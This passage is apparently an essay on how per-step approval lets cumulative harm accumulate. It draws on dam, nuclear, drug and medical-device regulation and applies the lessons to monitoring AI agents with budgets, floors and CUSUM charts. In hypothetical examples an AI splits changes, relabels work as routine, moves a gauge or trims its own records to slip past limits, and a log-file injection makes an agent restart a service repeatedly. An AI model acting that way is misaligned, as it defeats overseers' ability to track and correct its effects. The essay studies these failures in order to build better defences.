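The experiment with testers looked for one obvious danger per session, so it can't show whether auto mode would stop a long series of harmless-looking changes. Work that spans several sessions is even less well tested. Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions.

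## How have regulators handled changes approved one at a time?

Public agencies have approved changes one at a time for decades, so they offer a much longer record to learn from. US agencies review how the government runs its dams, how nuclear plants alter their equipment, whether a new drug is nearly as good as an old one, and whether a new medical device resembles an earlier one. In each case, an approval can change what the next request is compared with.

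### Dams on the Columbia River

The US Endangered Species Act forbids federal agencies from taking actions that are likely to jeopardize a protected species. Before acting, an agency must consult wildlife officials, who write a *biological opinion* on the likely effects. Salmon and steelhead trout must pass federal dams on the Columbia and Snake rivers to reach the sea. The National Marine Fisheries Service, now called NOAA Fisheries, writes the opinions for these dams.

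Under the regulations, the baseline for these opinions includes the effects of all past and present human activity in the area, as well as the expected effects of federal projects that have passed consultation but don't exist yet. An approved canal would therefore join the baseline long before it opened. Officials add the effects of the new action to the baseline and judge the total, so including earlier approvals doesn't hide their effects, as it can when an impact measure subtracts a stepwise baseline.

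In 2000 the Fisheries Service added the effects of the proposed dam operations to the harm the fish already faced, and concluded that the operations would jeopardize eight of the protected species. In 2004 it switched to a method closer to subtraction, which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described in *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2008). Officials put the existing dams, and the past and present effects of running them, into the baseline. They treated some operations for irrigation, flood control and power as obligations outside the review. They then compared the proposal with a hypothetical way of running the dams, supposedly the best possible for the fish, and considered the fish's wider situation only if the difference was appreciable. They concluded that the dams would jeopardize none of the 13 protected species over the next ten years,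 although they pointed to no improvement in the fish's condition.

The court rejected the method. It wrote that the method could allow a species to be destroyed gradually, as long as each step was modest enough, and called this a "slow slide into oblivion". The judges accepted that the dams themselves belong in the baseline, because they already exist. But the government chooses how to run them, so the effects of running them belong in the action under review.

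In the river example from earlier sections, the court's rule works like the gate that measured the effect on salmon. Officials would reject the 30th plan, which takes the flow below the 50 units that salmon need, and any later plan that lowered the flow further. The rule therefore limits the total decline but does little to slow it before that limit is reached. The court also required officials to consider whether a species can recover, since it may survive long after recovery is no longer possible. If salmon needed 65 units to recover, a reviewer could start to object at the 17th plan.

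Under the ruling, an agency jeopardizes a species only if it causes "some new jeopardy", meaning that the species ends up worse off than it was just before the action. The agency doesn't have to repair damage from earlier decisions.

The results were slow and incomplete. A district court had found the opinion unlawful in 2005 and ordered more water past certain dams that summer. It gave the Fisheries Service a year to rewrite the opinion but left the old one in place in the meantime, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed this. Judges had also faulted the 1993 and 2000 opinions. The 2000 opinion relied on measures to make up for the dams' harm, but the court found that some had not gone through consultation and others were not reasonably certain to happen. Courts were still deciding cases about the same dams eight years after the appeal, including *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine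 Fisheries Service* (2016) in the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon.

Measures meant to offset harm can cause harm themselves. In the Ninth Circuit's *Wild Fish Conservancy v. Kenneth Salazar* (2010), a salmon hatchery meant to offset a dam's impact may have threatened another protected fish, the bull trout. A reviewer who looked only at salmon numbers would have seen the hatchery as only a benefit.

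### Risk allowances at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes a more numerical approach. The owner of a nuclear plant can ask to change the terms of its licence, for example to test certain valves less often. Under the NRC's 2018 guide *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, the owner can support the request with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how accidents could start at that plant and how often.

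Under the guide, a change has to be acceptable on both the expected frequency of accidents that damage the reactor core and the expected frequency of a *large early release*, in which radioactive material escapes before emergency measures can protect people nearby. The table gives the limits as accidents per million years of running one reactor.

| Increase caused by the change | Core damage | Large early release | How the NRC treats the request |
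|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | Below 1 | Below 0.1 | Considers it without requiring a figure for the plant's total risk |
| Moderate | 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | Considers it only if the total is below 100 for core damage, or 10 for release |
| Large | Above 10 | Above 1 | Would not normally consider it |

The middle row combines a limit on each step with a limit on the total. Suppose a plant has a core damage figure of 20 and its owner keeps asking for changes that add 9 each. After eight changes the total is 92, and a ninth would take it past 100. The limit on the total doesn't depend on a starting date because risk has a natural zero, which many effects of AI plans lack. A reviewer needs to know how risky the plant is now, but not how risky it was when it opened or would have been without the changes.

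The top row allows many small increases to add up. If each change adds 0.9 instead of 9, the same plant passes 100 after 89 changes, and the guide has no numerical limit that automatically blocks the ninetieth. The NRC says only that the focus should be on lowering the risk if a plant's total seems to be considerably above 100.

Cumulative tracking is meant to cover the gap. The NRC asks owners to report the calculated effect of each earlier change that the plant's risk model doesn't yet include. Once the model includes a change, the owner can stop listing it separately, but its risk still counts towards the total. If a request is close to the limits, the owner should also explain the combined effect of past changes and the trend in risk. One stated purpose is to show that owners use risk models to reduce risk as well as to justify increases.

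This depends on the model being right, which is hard to confirm from experience. At a rate of 100 core damage accidents per million reactor-years, a hundred reactors running for a century would be expected to have only one. The NRC therefore treats its boundaries as approximate and reviews a request more intensively the nearer it comes to one. It also recognises that some interactions between changes are hard to model. Judging how well the system has worked would take a history of the total risk at each plant, which a guide of this kind can't provide. Owners are also free to use other methods.

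The NRC lets holders of one type of licence change certain design information without prior approval, using criteria from a rule called 10 CFR 50.59. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* reports that since June 11, 2026 the agency has accepted an industry method as an alternative to those criteria. The new method is supposed to save time by making better use of risk information. A record of accumulated risk matters more for these changes because nobody at the NRC sees each one beforehand.

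### Drugs that are not much worse than the last one

When an effective treatment exists, doctors usually consider it unethical to give trial patients a placebo. Researchers instead run a *non-inferiority trial*, which tests only whether the new drug is worse than the existing one by more than an agreed margin. A drug that passes can become the standard for the next trial, even if it is slightly worse than the drug it was compared with. Over several trials, these small losses of effect can add up. Trial statisticians call this *bio-creep*.

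Regulators typically want a new drug to keep at least half of the old one's effect. If every drug kept exactly half, the third replacement would have an eighth of the original effect. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, tested whether this kind of decline would occur by simulating series of one placebo-controlled trial followed by ten non-inferiority trials. They ran 1,000 series for each combination of the new drugs' average effect, the variation between them and the size of the trials.

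Patients on a placebo had the bad outcome, such as death, at 1.5 times the rate of patients taking the first drug. The researchers called a drug ineffective if this ratio was 1.1 or less and harmful if it was below 1. The table shows the highest percentage, across the settings they tried, of series in which at least one such drug was approved.

| What happened in the series | Ineffective drug approved | Harmful drug approved |
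|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs kept the same effect | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Their effect varied at random between trials | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Their effect declined steadily | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| Their effect declined and analysts ignored uncertainty about it | 48% | 36% |

Bio-creep was rare if existing drugs kept their effect. In six of the nine combinations tested with the smallest trials, the figure for ineffective drugs was 0.6% or less. The test required strong statistical evidence that a new drug kept half the effect, so a drug that truly kept only half would seldom pass. The standard also changed only when a newly approved drug had a higher estimated effect than the current standard. Finally, the new drugs came from a population that didn't get worse over time, so the standard's true effect went up as often as down.

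The risk rose when the existing drug no longer worked as well as its record suggested. In one scenario, the share of trial patients who could benefit from any drug of that type fell from 95% to 45% over the 11 trials, perhaps because patients who did well on an existing drug no longer volunteered. A useless drug then looks almost as good as the existing one, which now does little for these patients. Analysts who assume the existing drug still has its old effect will credit the new drug with most of that effect too. Larger trials gave much less protection here. With 500 bad outcomes in each trial instead of 100, the highest risk was still 10.2%, compared with 1.0% when drugs kept their effect.

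The researchers also varied the source of new drugs while the effect of existing drugs was declining. New drugs either came from a fixed population or were on average slightly weaker than the current standard, as if each company had imitated the latest product. In one combination of settings, 23.3% of the imitating series led to an ineffective approval, while none of the series from the fixed population did. The same margin can therefore be safe or unsafe depending on whether the proposals lean in one direction.

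An overestimate in the first trial also affected every later comparison. In one combination, 19 of the 1,000 series ended with the approval of an ineffective drug. In those series, the first trial had overestimated the original drug by more, on average, than in the other series, putting its ratio at about 1.9 instead of 1.7. Similarly, a reviewer who measures an AI's cumulative effect from a badly recorded first day could carry that error into every later comparison.

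*A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) is more pessimistic, finding that the risk may be great even when the standard drug's effect stays constant. The studies disagree partly because they define harm differently. Everson-Stewart and Emerson counted drugs that do almost nothing, while the later study counted any drug that kept too little of the standard's effect, because a patient with pneumonia who gets a meaningfully weaker antibiotic is worse off even if it has some effect. The later study recommends comparing new drugs with the best available treatment, regardless of which drug was approved most recently.

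A further weakness of real trials, which simulations of perfect compliance leave out, is that some patients switch treatments. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Switching makes the two groups more alike, and a non-inferiority trial passes a drug when the groups' results are similar enough. In an ordinary trial, where the new drug has to do better, switching would make it less likely to pass. An approval gate for AI plans resembles the non-inferiority trial, since a reviewer who measures badly will tend to find no difference and approve.

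Evidence about actual practice is less direct. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published trials, reaches the conclusion in its title and suggests that some researchers may set wide margins to avoid the cost of very large trials. Its finding is about margins and doesn't show that treatments have got worse from one generation to the next. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, raises the same worry about stents and artificial valves that are tested only against the previous generation. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends tying margins at least partly to the original placebo-controlled trials, which would provide a fixed baseline without giving any new patient a placebo.

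### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

The comparison is even looser for many medical devices. Under the 510(k) procedure, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a new device if it is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, a device already legally on the market. The FDA may have cleared the predicate by comparing it with an older device, and so on back to devices sold before the 1976 law that set up the system.

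In July 2008, the FDA cleared the DePuy ASR XL, an artificial hip in which metal moves against metal, without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) uses FDA documents, some obtained through freedom of information requests, to trace the hip's ancestry back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 hip sockets. About 13% of patients who received the hip needed another operation within five years, according to the joint registry for England and Wales. That was more than four times the rate for all hip replacements.

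Many of the early devices in the chain had never been tested for safety and effectiveness, so a finding of equivalence showed only that a new device was no worse than one of unknown quality. A manufacturer could also claim equivalence to pieces of several devices, which did not establish whether the pieces worked well together. A device that its maker had voluntarily recalled could still serve as a predicate, unless the FDA had formally removed it or a court had found against it. Some files contained very little evidence. The FDA's (2004) clearance of a metal hip system made by another company, Biomet, lists both clinical and non-clinical testing as "None provided".

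The hip may not have failed because of gradual drift. The FDA didn't measure how much each of the 95 steps reduced safety, and a few large changes may have done most of the damage. The FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* reports an analysis of more than 2,000 failed implants, which found that heavier wear may be associated with features including larger ball heads and shallower sockets. The implants also wore faster than predicted from the laboratory tests submitted for clearance. A good enough test at each step, such as a clinical trial for each major redesign, might have prevented the worst of the damage. The same may be true of the documents that AI models damaged mostly in a few bad edits.

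Monitoring of patient outcomes found the problem sooner than any review of the chain of clearances. The Australian joint registry reported an unusually high rate of repeat operations in September 2008, two months after the US clearance. DePuy withdrew the hip in Australia in 2009 and worldwide in 2010. The FDA ordered follow-up studies from all five US manufacturers of metal-on-metal hips in 2011, proposed stricter rules in 2013 and made them final in 2016. Each manufacturer then had to stop selling its metal-on-metal total hips until it had shown with scientific evidence that they were safe and effective. The FDA lists no such device as approved for sale in the US. The rule did what it was meant to do, but it came more than seven years after the first registry warning. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reports that more than half a million US patients had metal-on-metal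 hips.

The remedy also covered only one type of device and left the 510(k) procedure in place. Citeline's *Standards, Not Predicates Emphasized In Finalized Alternative 510(k) Pathway* describes an alternative route in which a device is judged mainly against agreed technical standards. For the ordinary route, the FDA drafted guidance in 2023 on choosing better predicates, such as devices cleared using well-established methods. In early 2026 the FDA still listed that guidance as "under construction".

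### Rules against splitting a change

A manufacturer can make minor changes to a device it already sells without a new clearance, which gives it a reason to split a major redesign into minor changes. The FDA deals with this by telling manufacturers to compare each altered device with the version the agency most recently cleared. If a company makes an implant's metal shell 3% thinner five times, it has to assess the total reduction of about 14% from the cleared version. AGG's *When It's Time to Change, You've Got to Rearrange* (2016), a law firm's summary of later draft guidance, adds that manufacturers should assess simultaneous changes both individually and together.

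The rule keeps the baseline fixed only between clearances, while the company decides on changes for itself. Once the FDA clears the thinner shell, that version becomes the baseline for the next round, and other companies can use it as a predicate too. A chain of 95 devices can therefore drift through the agency's own approvals while complying with the rule at every step.

An owner can also combine a risky change with an unrelated improvement so that the net increase in risk looks small. The NRC accepts combined requests, but the changes should normally be related, and the owner has to assess them separately and together. If any change increases risk, the owner has to calculate how much each change contributes. An owner should not offset a higher risk from a fairly likely event, such as a ruptured tube in a steam generator, with a lower risk from an unlikely one, such as an earthquake. These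 conditions would also have stopped the AI that closed a town's water channel to make room for its own pumps.

If an owner later wants to alter one part of a combined change, it has to check whether the whole change would still have been acceptable with that alteration. This closes a loophole in any rule that judges a series of plans as one plan. Otherwise, a proposer could win approval for a combined change and then remove the parts that made it acceptable.

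The dam case also involved splitting. The Fisheries Service separated the operations it considered unavoidable from those it considered optional, and reviewed only the optional ones. This reduced the part of the activity that counted as a request, without making any single request smaller. An AI system could do the same by describing most of its work as routine maintenance of earlier plans.

### How far this carries over to AI plans

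In all four regimes, officials or companies had some freedom to choose what a proposal was compared with, and that choice could decide the result. The Fisheries Service found no jeopardy after redefining the baseline, and a device maker picks its own predicate. An AI that describes a project's current state has similar freedom, so a reviewer should get the baseline from another source.

The comparison is weakest on speed. The hip's 95 ancestors spanned more than five decades, whereas a reviewer who approves one request a minute would get through 95 in about an hour and a half. The registry could count repeat operations only after patients had lived with the hip, and the lawsuit over the 2004 dam opinion took more than three years to reach its final appeal ruling. If an AI's changes take effect within hours, such remedies arrive after the series has ended. Slower approval would help but would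 also remove much of the reason for using the AI.

The NRC can ask engineers to examine a proposal in detail because requests arrive at a pace they can handle. Reviewers of AI agents can't examine hundreds of small actions this closely, and in Anthropic's experiment they were already missing dangerous commands more often after 50 requests. But records are easier to keep in software. Ardaugh and colleagues needed document requests to reconstruct one device's ancestry, while a program can easily log every approved change and compare the combined result with the first version. This is easier to do for files and permissions than for effects on people.

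Drug companies compete and try different ideas, so some of their products are better than the standard and others worse. In the simulations, this variety kept bio-creep rare as long as existing drugs kept their effect. An AI's plans probably vary less, and each one starts from the results of the last, which is closer to the scenario in which each new drug imitated the current standard. A company can also lose its licence, pay damages or have to recall its product, so it has reasons for caution that a model may lack.

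Outsiders detected much of the cumulative harm. Environmental groups sued over the dams, joint registries counted the failed hip implants, and university researchers traced the predicate devices. They could do this because they had access to biological opinions, clearance files and registry reports. The NRC similarly wants the analysis behind its decisions open to public review. The approvals a company gives its own AI agents are usually private, so unless the company lets an outsider examine the whole series, only the people who approved each step will be in a position to notice the drift.

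## Which approval rules catch drift, and what do they cost?

People who approve one step at a time will notice drift only if their rule takes earlier plans into account. Suppose again that the AI proposes a plan every month that takes 2% of the water reaching its pumps, and that a lasting drought cuts the flow by 10% in month three. With only the 2% limit on each plan, all 35 plans pass and 44.4 units remain. The five rules in the table keep that limit and add different ways of accounting for earlier plans.

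| Addition to the 2% limit | Plans passed | Final flow | What it wrongly blocks | What someone must remember |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% limit on the AI's total reduction, against the inaction baseline | 11 | 72.1 | Small, valuable plans that come late | The starting state and the time since |
| Budget of 20 points, from which each plan spends the percentage it takes | 10 | 73.5 | Late plans, even if earlier ones did no lasting harm | The balance |
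| Floor of 50 units | 29 | 50.1 | Every plan in a month when the weather alone takes the river below 50 | Only the floor |
| Yearly review that stops the AI if the flow is over 20% below the first day's | 12 | 70.6 | Plans that follow a loss somebody else caused | A snapshot of the first day |
| Report showing each plan against several baselines | Up to the reviewer | – | Nothing by itself | Everything above |

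The limits of 20% and 50 units are arbitrary, so the numbers show how the rules behave, not which is the strictest.

### A limit on the total

A limit on single actions is easy to run. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a ceiling on what a customer-service agent may do alone, such as the largest refund it can issue, with anything larger going to a person. The ceiling requires no record of past actions, and it works even when the agent is confident and wrong. But it can't limit the combined effect of many actions that each fall below it.

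*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) turns a user's request into limits on single actions, such as $200 per transfer, and on running counts, such as three emails in all. An ordinary program, not a language model, checks every proposed action and keeps the counts. In one example, an attacker plants text in a log file that makes an agent restart a service again and again. Each restart is within the agent's permissions, but the service is never available for long. A limit on total restarts would catch this, while comparing snapshots could miss it because the service is running before and after each restart.

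On the hardest of four security benchmarks, the framework cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.7% to 16.5% without making the agent worse at its tasks. The framework also restricts which tools the agent may use and whom it may email, so this result doesn't show how much the totals contributed.

The framework also has softer limits on the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something and the amount of text processed. Each limit is set at the level that 95% of past harmless runs of similar tasks stayed below. If new tasks resemble the old ones, between 5% and 15% of harmless runs will exceed at least one of the three. When that happens, the monitor prompts the agent to reconsider and raises the limit to 1.5 times its previous value. After five interruptions the limit is 7.6 times the original, so an agent that keeps going can get past it. The limits that come from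 the user's request don't rise.

### Spending from a budget

A total limit applies to the river's current distance from its baseline, while a budget adds up what each plan has used. If the AI removes a pump, the total limit leaves more room for later plans, but the budget recovers only if the reviewer gives refunds. Without refunds, the budget gives the AI no reason to close the upstream town's channel, because raising the flow restores none of the budget.

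The same feature lets harmless changes use up the budget. Suppose the AI tests ten sites by running a pump at each for one month and then removing it. The river returns to its normal flow, but the tests have used all 20 points, so the gate rejects every later plan.

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a budget without refunds for military agents. Each action *a* gets an irreversibility score ι(*a*) between 0 and 1, and the total after *t* actions is

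*I*(*t*) = ι(*a*₁) + ι(*a*₂) + … + ι(*a*ₜ)

The agent pauses for human authorisation when the total points for its actions reach a limit that the commander chose. It must also present its planned actions and the points they will use. In a worked example, eight drones can each use up to 5 points but only 25 as a group, so they can't all use their full allowance. An agent with a limit of 5 pauses after 500 actions that score 0.01 each. That pause is useful only if those small effects add up, and otherwise wastes the commander's time.

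*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates fifty purchasing agents that share one company's budget. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company can tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable losses in a trading day. Normally the agents buy independently and stay well within that limit, but a supplier's price alert gives them all a reason to buy at once. When each order was checked separately, every purchase was approved, and losses exceeded the limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. The same checks were safe with ten agents, but with a thousand, losses reached 48 times the limit. These agents act at the same time rather than one after another, but as in the river example, steps that are acceptable individually add up to too much.

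The shared budget kept every run within the limit. A program outside the agents estimates how much of each order's value the company could lose for good. It reserves that amount from the budget before the order goes ahead, and refuses the order if too little is left. An attacker who broke a $1.5 million transfer into small orders got all of it past the separate checks, but the budget let through only $459,000 however small the pieces were.

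The budget charges each order 52% of its value, a loss that only one order in twenty would exceed, although the average loss is 25%. The company therefore uses only about half of the risk it was willing to take. Routine orders also had to wait for the budget to refill after a burst of buying. Refilling it more often shortens the wait, but an attacker who spread a campaign over three periods got 72% of the campaign through.

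Mistakes in the charges matter even more. When the budget charged half the correct amount, 32% of runs went over the limit with no warning. Charging four times the correct amount let through only 5% of the proposed value, but a manager would notice that. In another test, the event that triggered the buying also cut the share of each order the company could recover from 75% to 25%. Losses then exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, while the account still showed them within it. A reviewer on the river has the same problem if a drought makes each unit of lost water more harmful than it was when the reviewer set the charges.

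*Insuring Every Action* (2026) treats the budget like an insurer's reserve. The system prices each action against a safe default written into a contract and takes the action only if its price is no more than what remains in the reserve. Otherwise, the system must choose a milder action, ask for permission or record that it could do neither.

### When the hospital comes last

A useful plan may arrive after less useful ones have used up the budget, as when the hospital needed water after 11 plans for golf courses. Raising the limit for the hospital would raise it for every later plan. In Mohammadi's design, a person can instead grant an exception from a separate, recorded allowance without changing the main budget. In the simulation, allowing up to 50 exceptions per period restored activity after a burst to 93% of normal and added $75,000 of exposure. The number of exceptions has to be limited,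 or an AI with many urgent requests can use them as a second budget.

The reviewer can also divide the budget in advance. *CENTRY* (2026) splits an organisation's total risk allowance among its data, its hardware and its models, and keeps estimating how much of each share is in use. If the river's reviewer set aside 6 of the 20 points for hospitals and drinking water, the golf courses could get at most seven plans approved, and the hospital wouldn't need to ask early. But the reviewer has to guess at the start which kinds of request will matter.

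### A floor that needs no history

The 20% cap against the starting state is a floor, since it stops any plan that would take the river below 80 units. But a floor based on what salmon need doesn't depend on when the AI started, so it stays the same when a new reviewer arrives, a new model replaces the old one or everybody forgets what the river used to be like. The limit on a nuclear plant's total risk works similarly.

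As with the earlier test on salmon, the drawback is that a floor does nothing until the river is almost down to it. A floor also counts changes the AI didn't cause against its plans. The AI gets 34 plans approved in normal weather and 29 in the drought, and if the drought alone took the river to 49 units, the gate would refuse even a tiny plan for the hospital.

The reviewer must also check that the flow will stay above the floor in dry months. Suppose the flow without the AI ranges from 60 units in dry months to 140 in wet ones. A reviewer who checks the 30th plan in a wet month finds 76 units left and approves it, but in the next dry month the same pumps leave 33. Although a floor requires no history, the reviewer still needs a forecast of the worst conditions the river is likely to face.

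### A yearly look at the old river

A periodic review lets the AI work without interruption between reviews and limits how long drift can go unnoticed. In the example, the first review comes after 12 plans, when the AI has taken 21.5% of the flow. With reviews every two years, it would have taken 38.4% by the first one. The interval should depend on the number of changes, not on the calendar, because an AI that makes a change every hour can make 35 in a day and a half.

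The reviewer also has to keep the first snapshot. If they replace it with the current flow at each review, they are no better off than the successive reviewers who never saw a loss of more than 21.5%.

Reviewing after the fact works only if somebody can reverse the changes. Mohammadi tested a rule that halted all the purchasing agents once observed losses reached a limit. When losses were visible immediately, they ended at 1.03 times the limit. When the reporting delay was as long as the burst of buying, they reached 2.2 times the limit, because the agents had already committed the money.

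### Several baselines in one report

A reviewer who compares the plan for month 35 with several baselines learns that that plan takes 2% of the present flow, that the AI's plans together take 50.7%, and that the river is 55.6% below its starting level. The gap between the first two figures comes from the AI's earlier plans, and the gap between the last two comes from the drought. No single baseline shows both gaps.

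But a reviewer still has to decide, and with several figures can pick the one that supports a decision already made. The reviewer can guard against this by stating in advance which figure leads to a refusal and using the others to explain it.

The report also takes time to read. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that people constantly asked for permission start approving requests by reflex. It recommends setting broad limits in advance, such as a budget, and individually approving only unusual requests. A report with several baselines suits those unusual requests, and Anthropic's figures on whole plans and single permission requests also support this.

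### How much does the reviewer have to remember?

Krakovna describes how much memory a baseline needs in terms of the *Markov property*. A baseline has this property if a designer can compute it from the previous state without knowing the path that led there. The stepwise baseline has this property.

To apply the inaction baseline, the reviewer has to know the starting state and how many months have passed, as well as the current state. For example, a river may carry 80 units today because the AI took 20 or because it was always that size, and an evaluator that starts fresh for each review can't tell which.

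One way around this is to pick a single state at random from the forecast without the AI and use it as the baseline at every step. That works if the world would hardly change without the AI. In the river example, though, a random month would almost always fall during the drought, so the baseline would be 10 units too low in months one and two.

The more general solution is to include the missing information in the description of the current state. If the river's state includes the flow, the date and the remaining budget, the reviewer needs only the latest state. *SafetyDrift* does this by recording the most sensitive data an agent has seen so far. The memory is still necessary, but it is now outside the evaluator, and somebody has to maintain it.

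### Who keeps the record?

Making sure that the record is right and that the AI hasn't changed it is usually harder than storing it. In Mohammadi's test, the record took up 240 bytes for each pending action, and checking and updating it took 2.6 millionths of a second. A version that survives crashes and runs on several machines would be slower.

The AI is the worst choice to keep the total, because it might drop the total when it compresses its notes, and a total that is too low gives it more room to act. Du and colleagues and Mohammadi both give the job to a separate program that the agent can't instruct. Mohammadi's program also classifies each action itself, so a compromised agent requesting a final payment can't get a lower charge by labeling it refundable.

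In practice, though, many of the records that an approval rule needs are kept in the systems that the agent works on. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. A good rule depends on the customer's recent refunds and on whether the shop has already repaid the order, and both facts are stored in the shop's own systems. If the agent can also edit customer accounts, routine cleanup might split one customer's account into two, each with no record of past refunds. The refund limit would then reset, although nobody intended it to.

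The same can happen on the river. Suppose the flow is at the 80-unit floor and the AI proposes moving the gauge to a better site downstream. The plan takes no water, so it passes every test on the flow. A stream carrying 15 units joins the river between the two sites, so the gauge now reads 95. Ten more pumping plans can then pass, which lowers the reading to 80 and the flow at the old site to 65.

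Changes to the gauge or the record therefore need their own approval, however little they seem to affect the world. Someone should also check the readings occasionally by other means, as Mohammadi does by comparing estimated losses with the receipts that arrive later. The first snapshot should date from before the AI starts work, because otherwise the AI can influence the baseline for later comparisons.

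A shared record also has to handle requests that arrive together. If two AIs each see that the budget has 2 points left and each uses 2, they exceed the budget although both followed the rule. Mohammadi's program avoids this by reserving the points before an action starts, confirming them when the action finishes and returning them if it doesn't happen.

### Telling slow drift from noise

Even when the record is correct, noise can hide drift. Suppose the river's monthly flow varies with the rain around an average of 100 units, with a standard deviation of 5, so about two-thirds of readings fall between 95 and 105. If some approved pumps then take 5 units more than their plan stated, no single reading will reveal it, because the river often carries 95 units anyway.

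Factories have long had this problem with machines that slowly go out of adjustment. One solution is a *Shewhart chart*, which tests each reading separately and raises an alarm if it is more than three standard deviations from its expected value. On the river, that means below 85 or above 115. Another is a *cumulative sum chart*, or *CUSUM*, which adds up small deviations. To look for a fall, the reviewer keeps a score

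*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *d*ₜ − *k*)

where *d*ₜ is the number of standard deviations by which the reading falls short of what the reviewer expected. The alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a limit *h*. Subtracting *k* each time keeps ordinary variation from building up, and the score never drops below zero, so a long run of good months can't hide a later loss.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of readings before an alarm when *k* is 0.5 and *h* is 5.

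| Size of the shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

After a shift of one standard deviation, the nearer Shewhart limit is two standard deviations from the new average, so about 2.3% of readings fall beyond it and an alarm takes about 44 readings (1/0.0228) on average. The CUSUM score rises by about 0.5 (1 − 0.5) per reading, so it takes roughly ten readings to reach 5. With monthly readings, a reviewer using CUSUM finds the extra pumping in under a year instead of nearly four, with fewer false alarms.

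The Shewhart chart detects large shifts slightly faster, so factories often run both. Similarly, when an approval rule limits both each plan and the total, the limit on each plan catches single large changes and the limit on the total catches slow ones.

These figures assume that the reviewer knows the normal average and standard deviation, and that each reading varies independently. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI agents. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) used a CUSUM to monitor agents for failure, because each step of a slowly drifting agent can look normal given the one before. On 1,002 runs with deliberately introduced failures, the CUSUM caught 9 percentage points more failures than a monitor without memory when the run lasted at most three steps after the failure began, and 40 points more when it lasted nine or more. But when Dubey calibrated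 the CUSUM on one model's runs and used it on another model, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it for the new model restored its accuracy.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar problem with drifting conversations. A CUSUM developed on one model caught only 6 of 18 drifting conversations with a second model and 1 of 18 with a third. A more sensitive rule caught 11 with the second model and 16 with the third, but it also raised alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 conversations that hadn't drifted.

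A reviewer must also choose where the expected value comes from. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulates agents that learn from each other while some of the facts they discuss change. Limits based on an early period raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned. Limits based on recent readings avoided these alarms, but they also adjusted to an agent that gradually began misleading the others. A CUSUM has the same weakness if its expected value comes from recent readings. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and catch every slow adversary.

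Helm and colleagues' monitor has access only to how the agents answer questions. A reviewer on the river also has a log of approved plans, and can chart the measured loss against the loss expected from the plans and the weather. This separates the AI's declared effects from everything else. Helm and colleagues expect the trade-off to remain for better-informed monitors, but say the question is open.

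### Effects that no rule measures

All five rules measure only the river's flow, so none of them would detect a plan whose pumps kill young salmon or warm the water. Comparing the flow with more baselines doesn't help. Dubey's monitor has a similar limitation. On a benchmark made by other researchers, it caught about half of the runs in which agents used more access than they should have, but under 4% of those in which they gave inaccurate information.

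Mohammadi's program counts any action it can't identify at the highest rate that might apply. That helps with an unfamiliar action, but not with a familiar one that has an unexpected effect. The reviewer can add measures, and Mohammadi suggests separate budgets for losses that don't convert into one another, such as money and private data. But each new measure adds errors. If a reviewer uses 20 independent tests and each wrongly refuses 1% of harmless plans, together they wrongly refuse about 18% of them.

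A running total covers only the effects that somebody chose to count, while a stored snapshot lets reviewers check for others later. If the reviewer also kept water samples and a fish survey from the first month, a biologist who became suspicious in year three could measure something that nobody had thought of at the start. Keeping a complete copy of a software project's original files costs very little, but a snapshot of a river means paying for a survey before anyone knows whether it will be useful.
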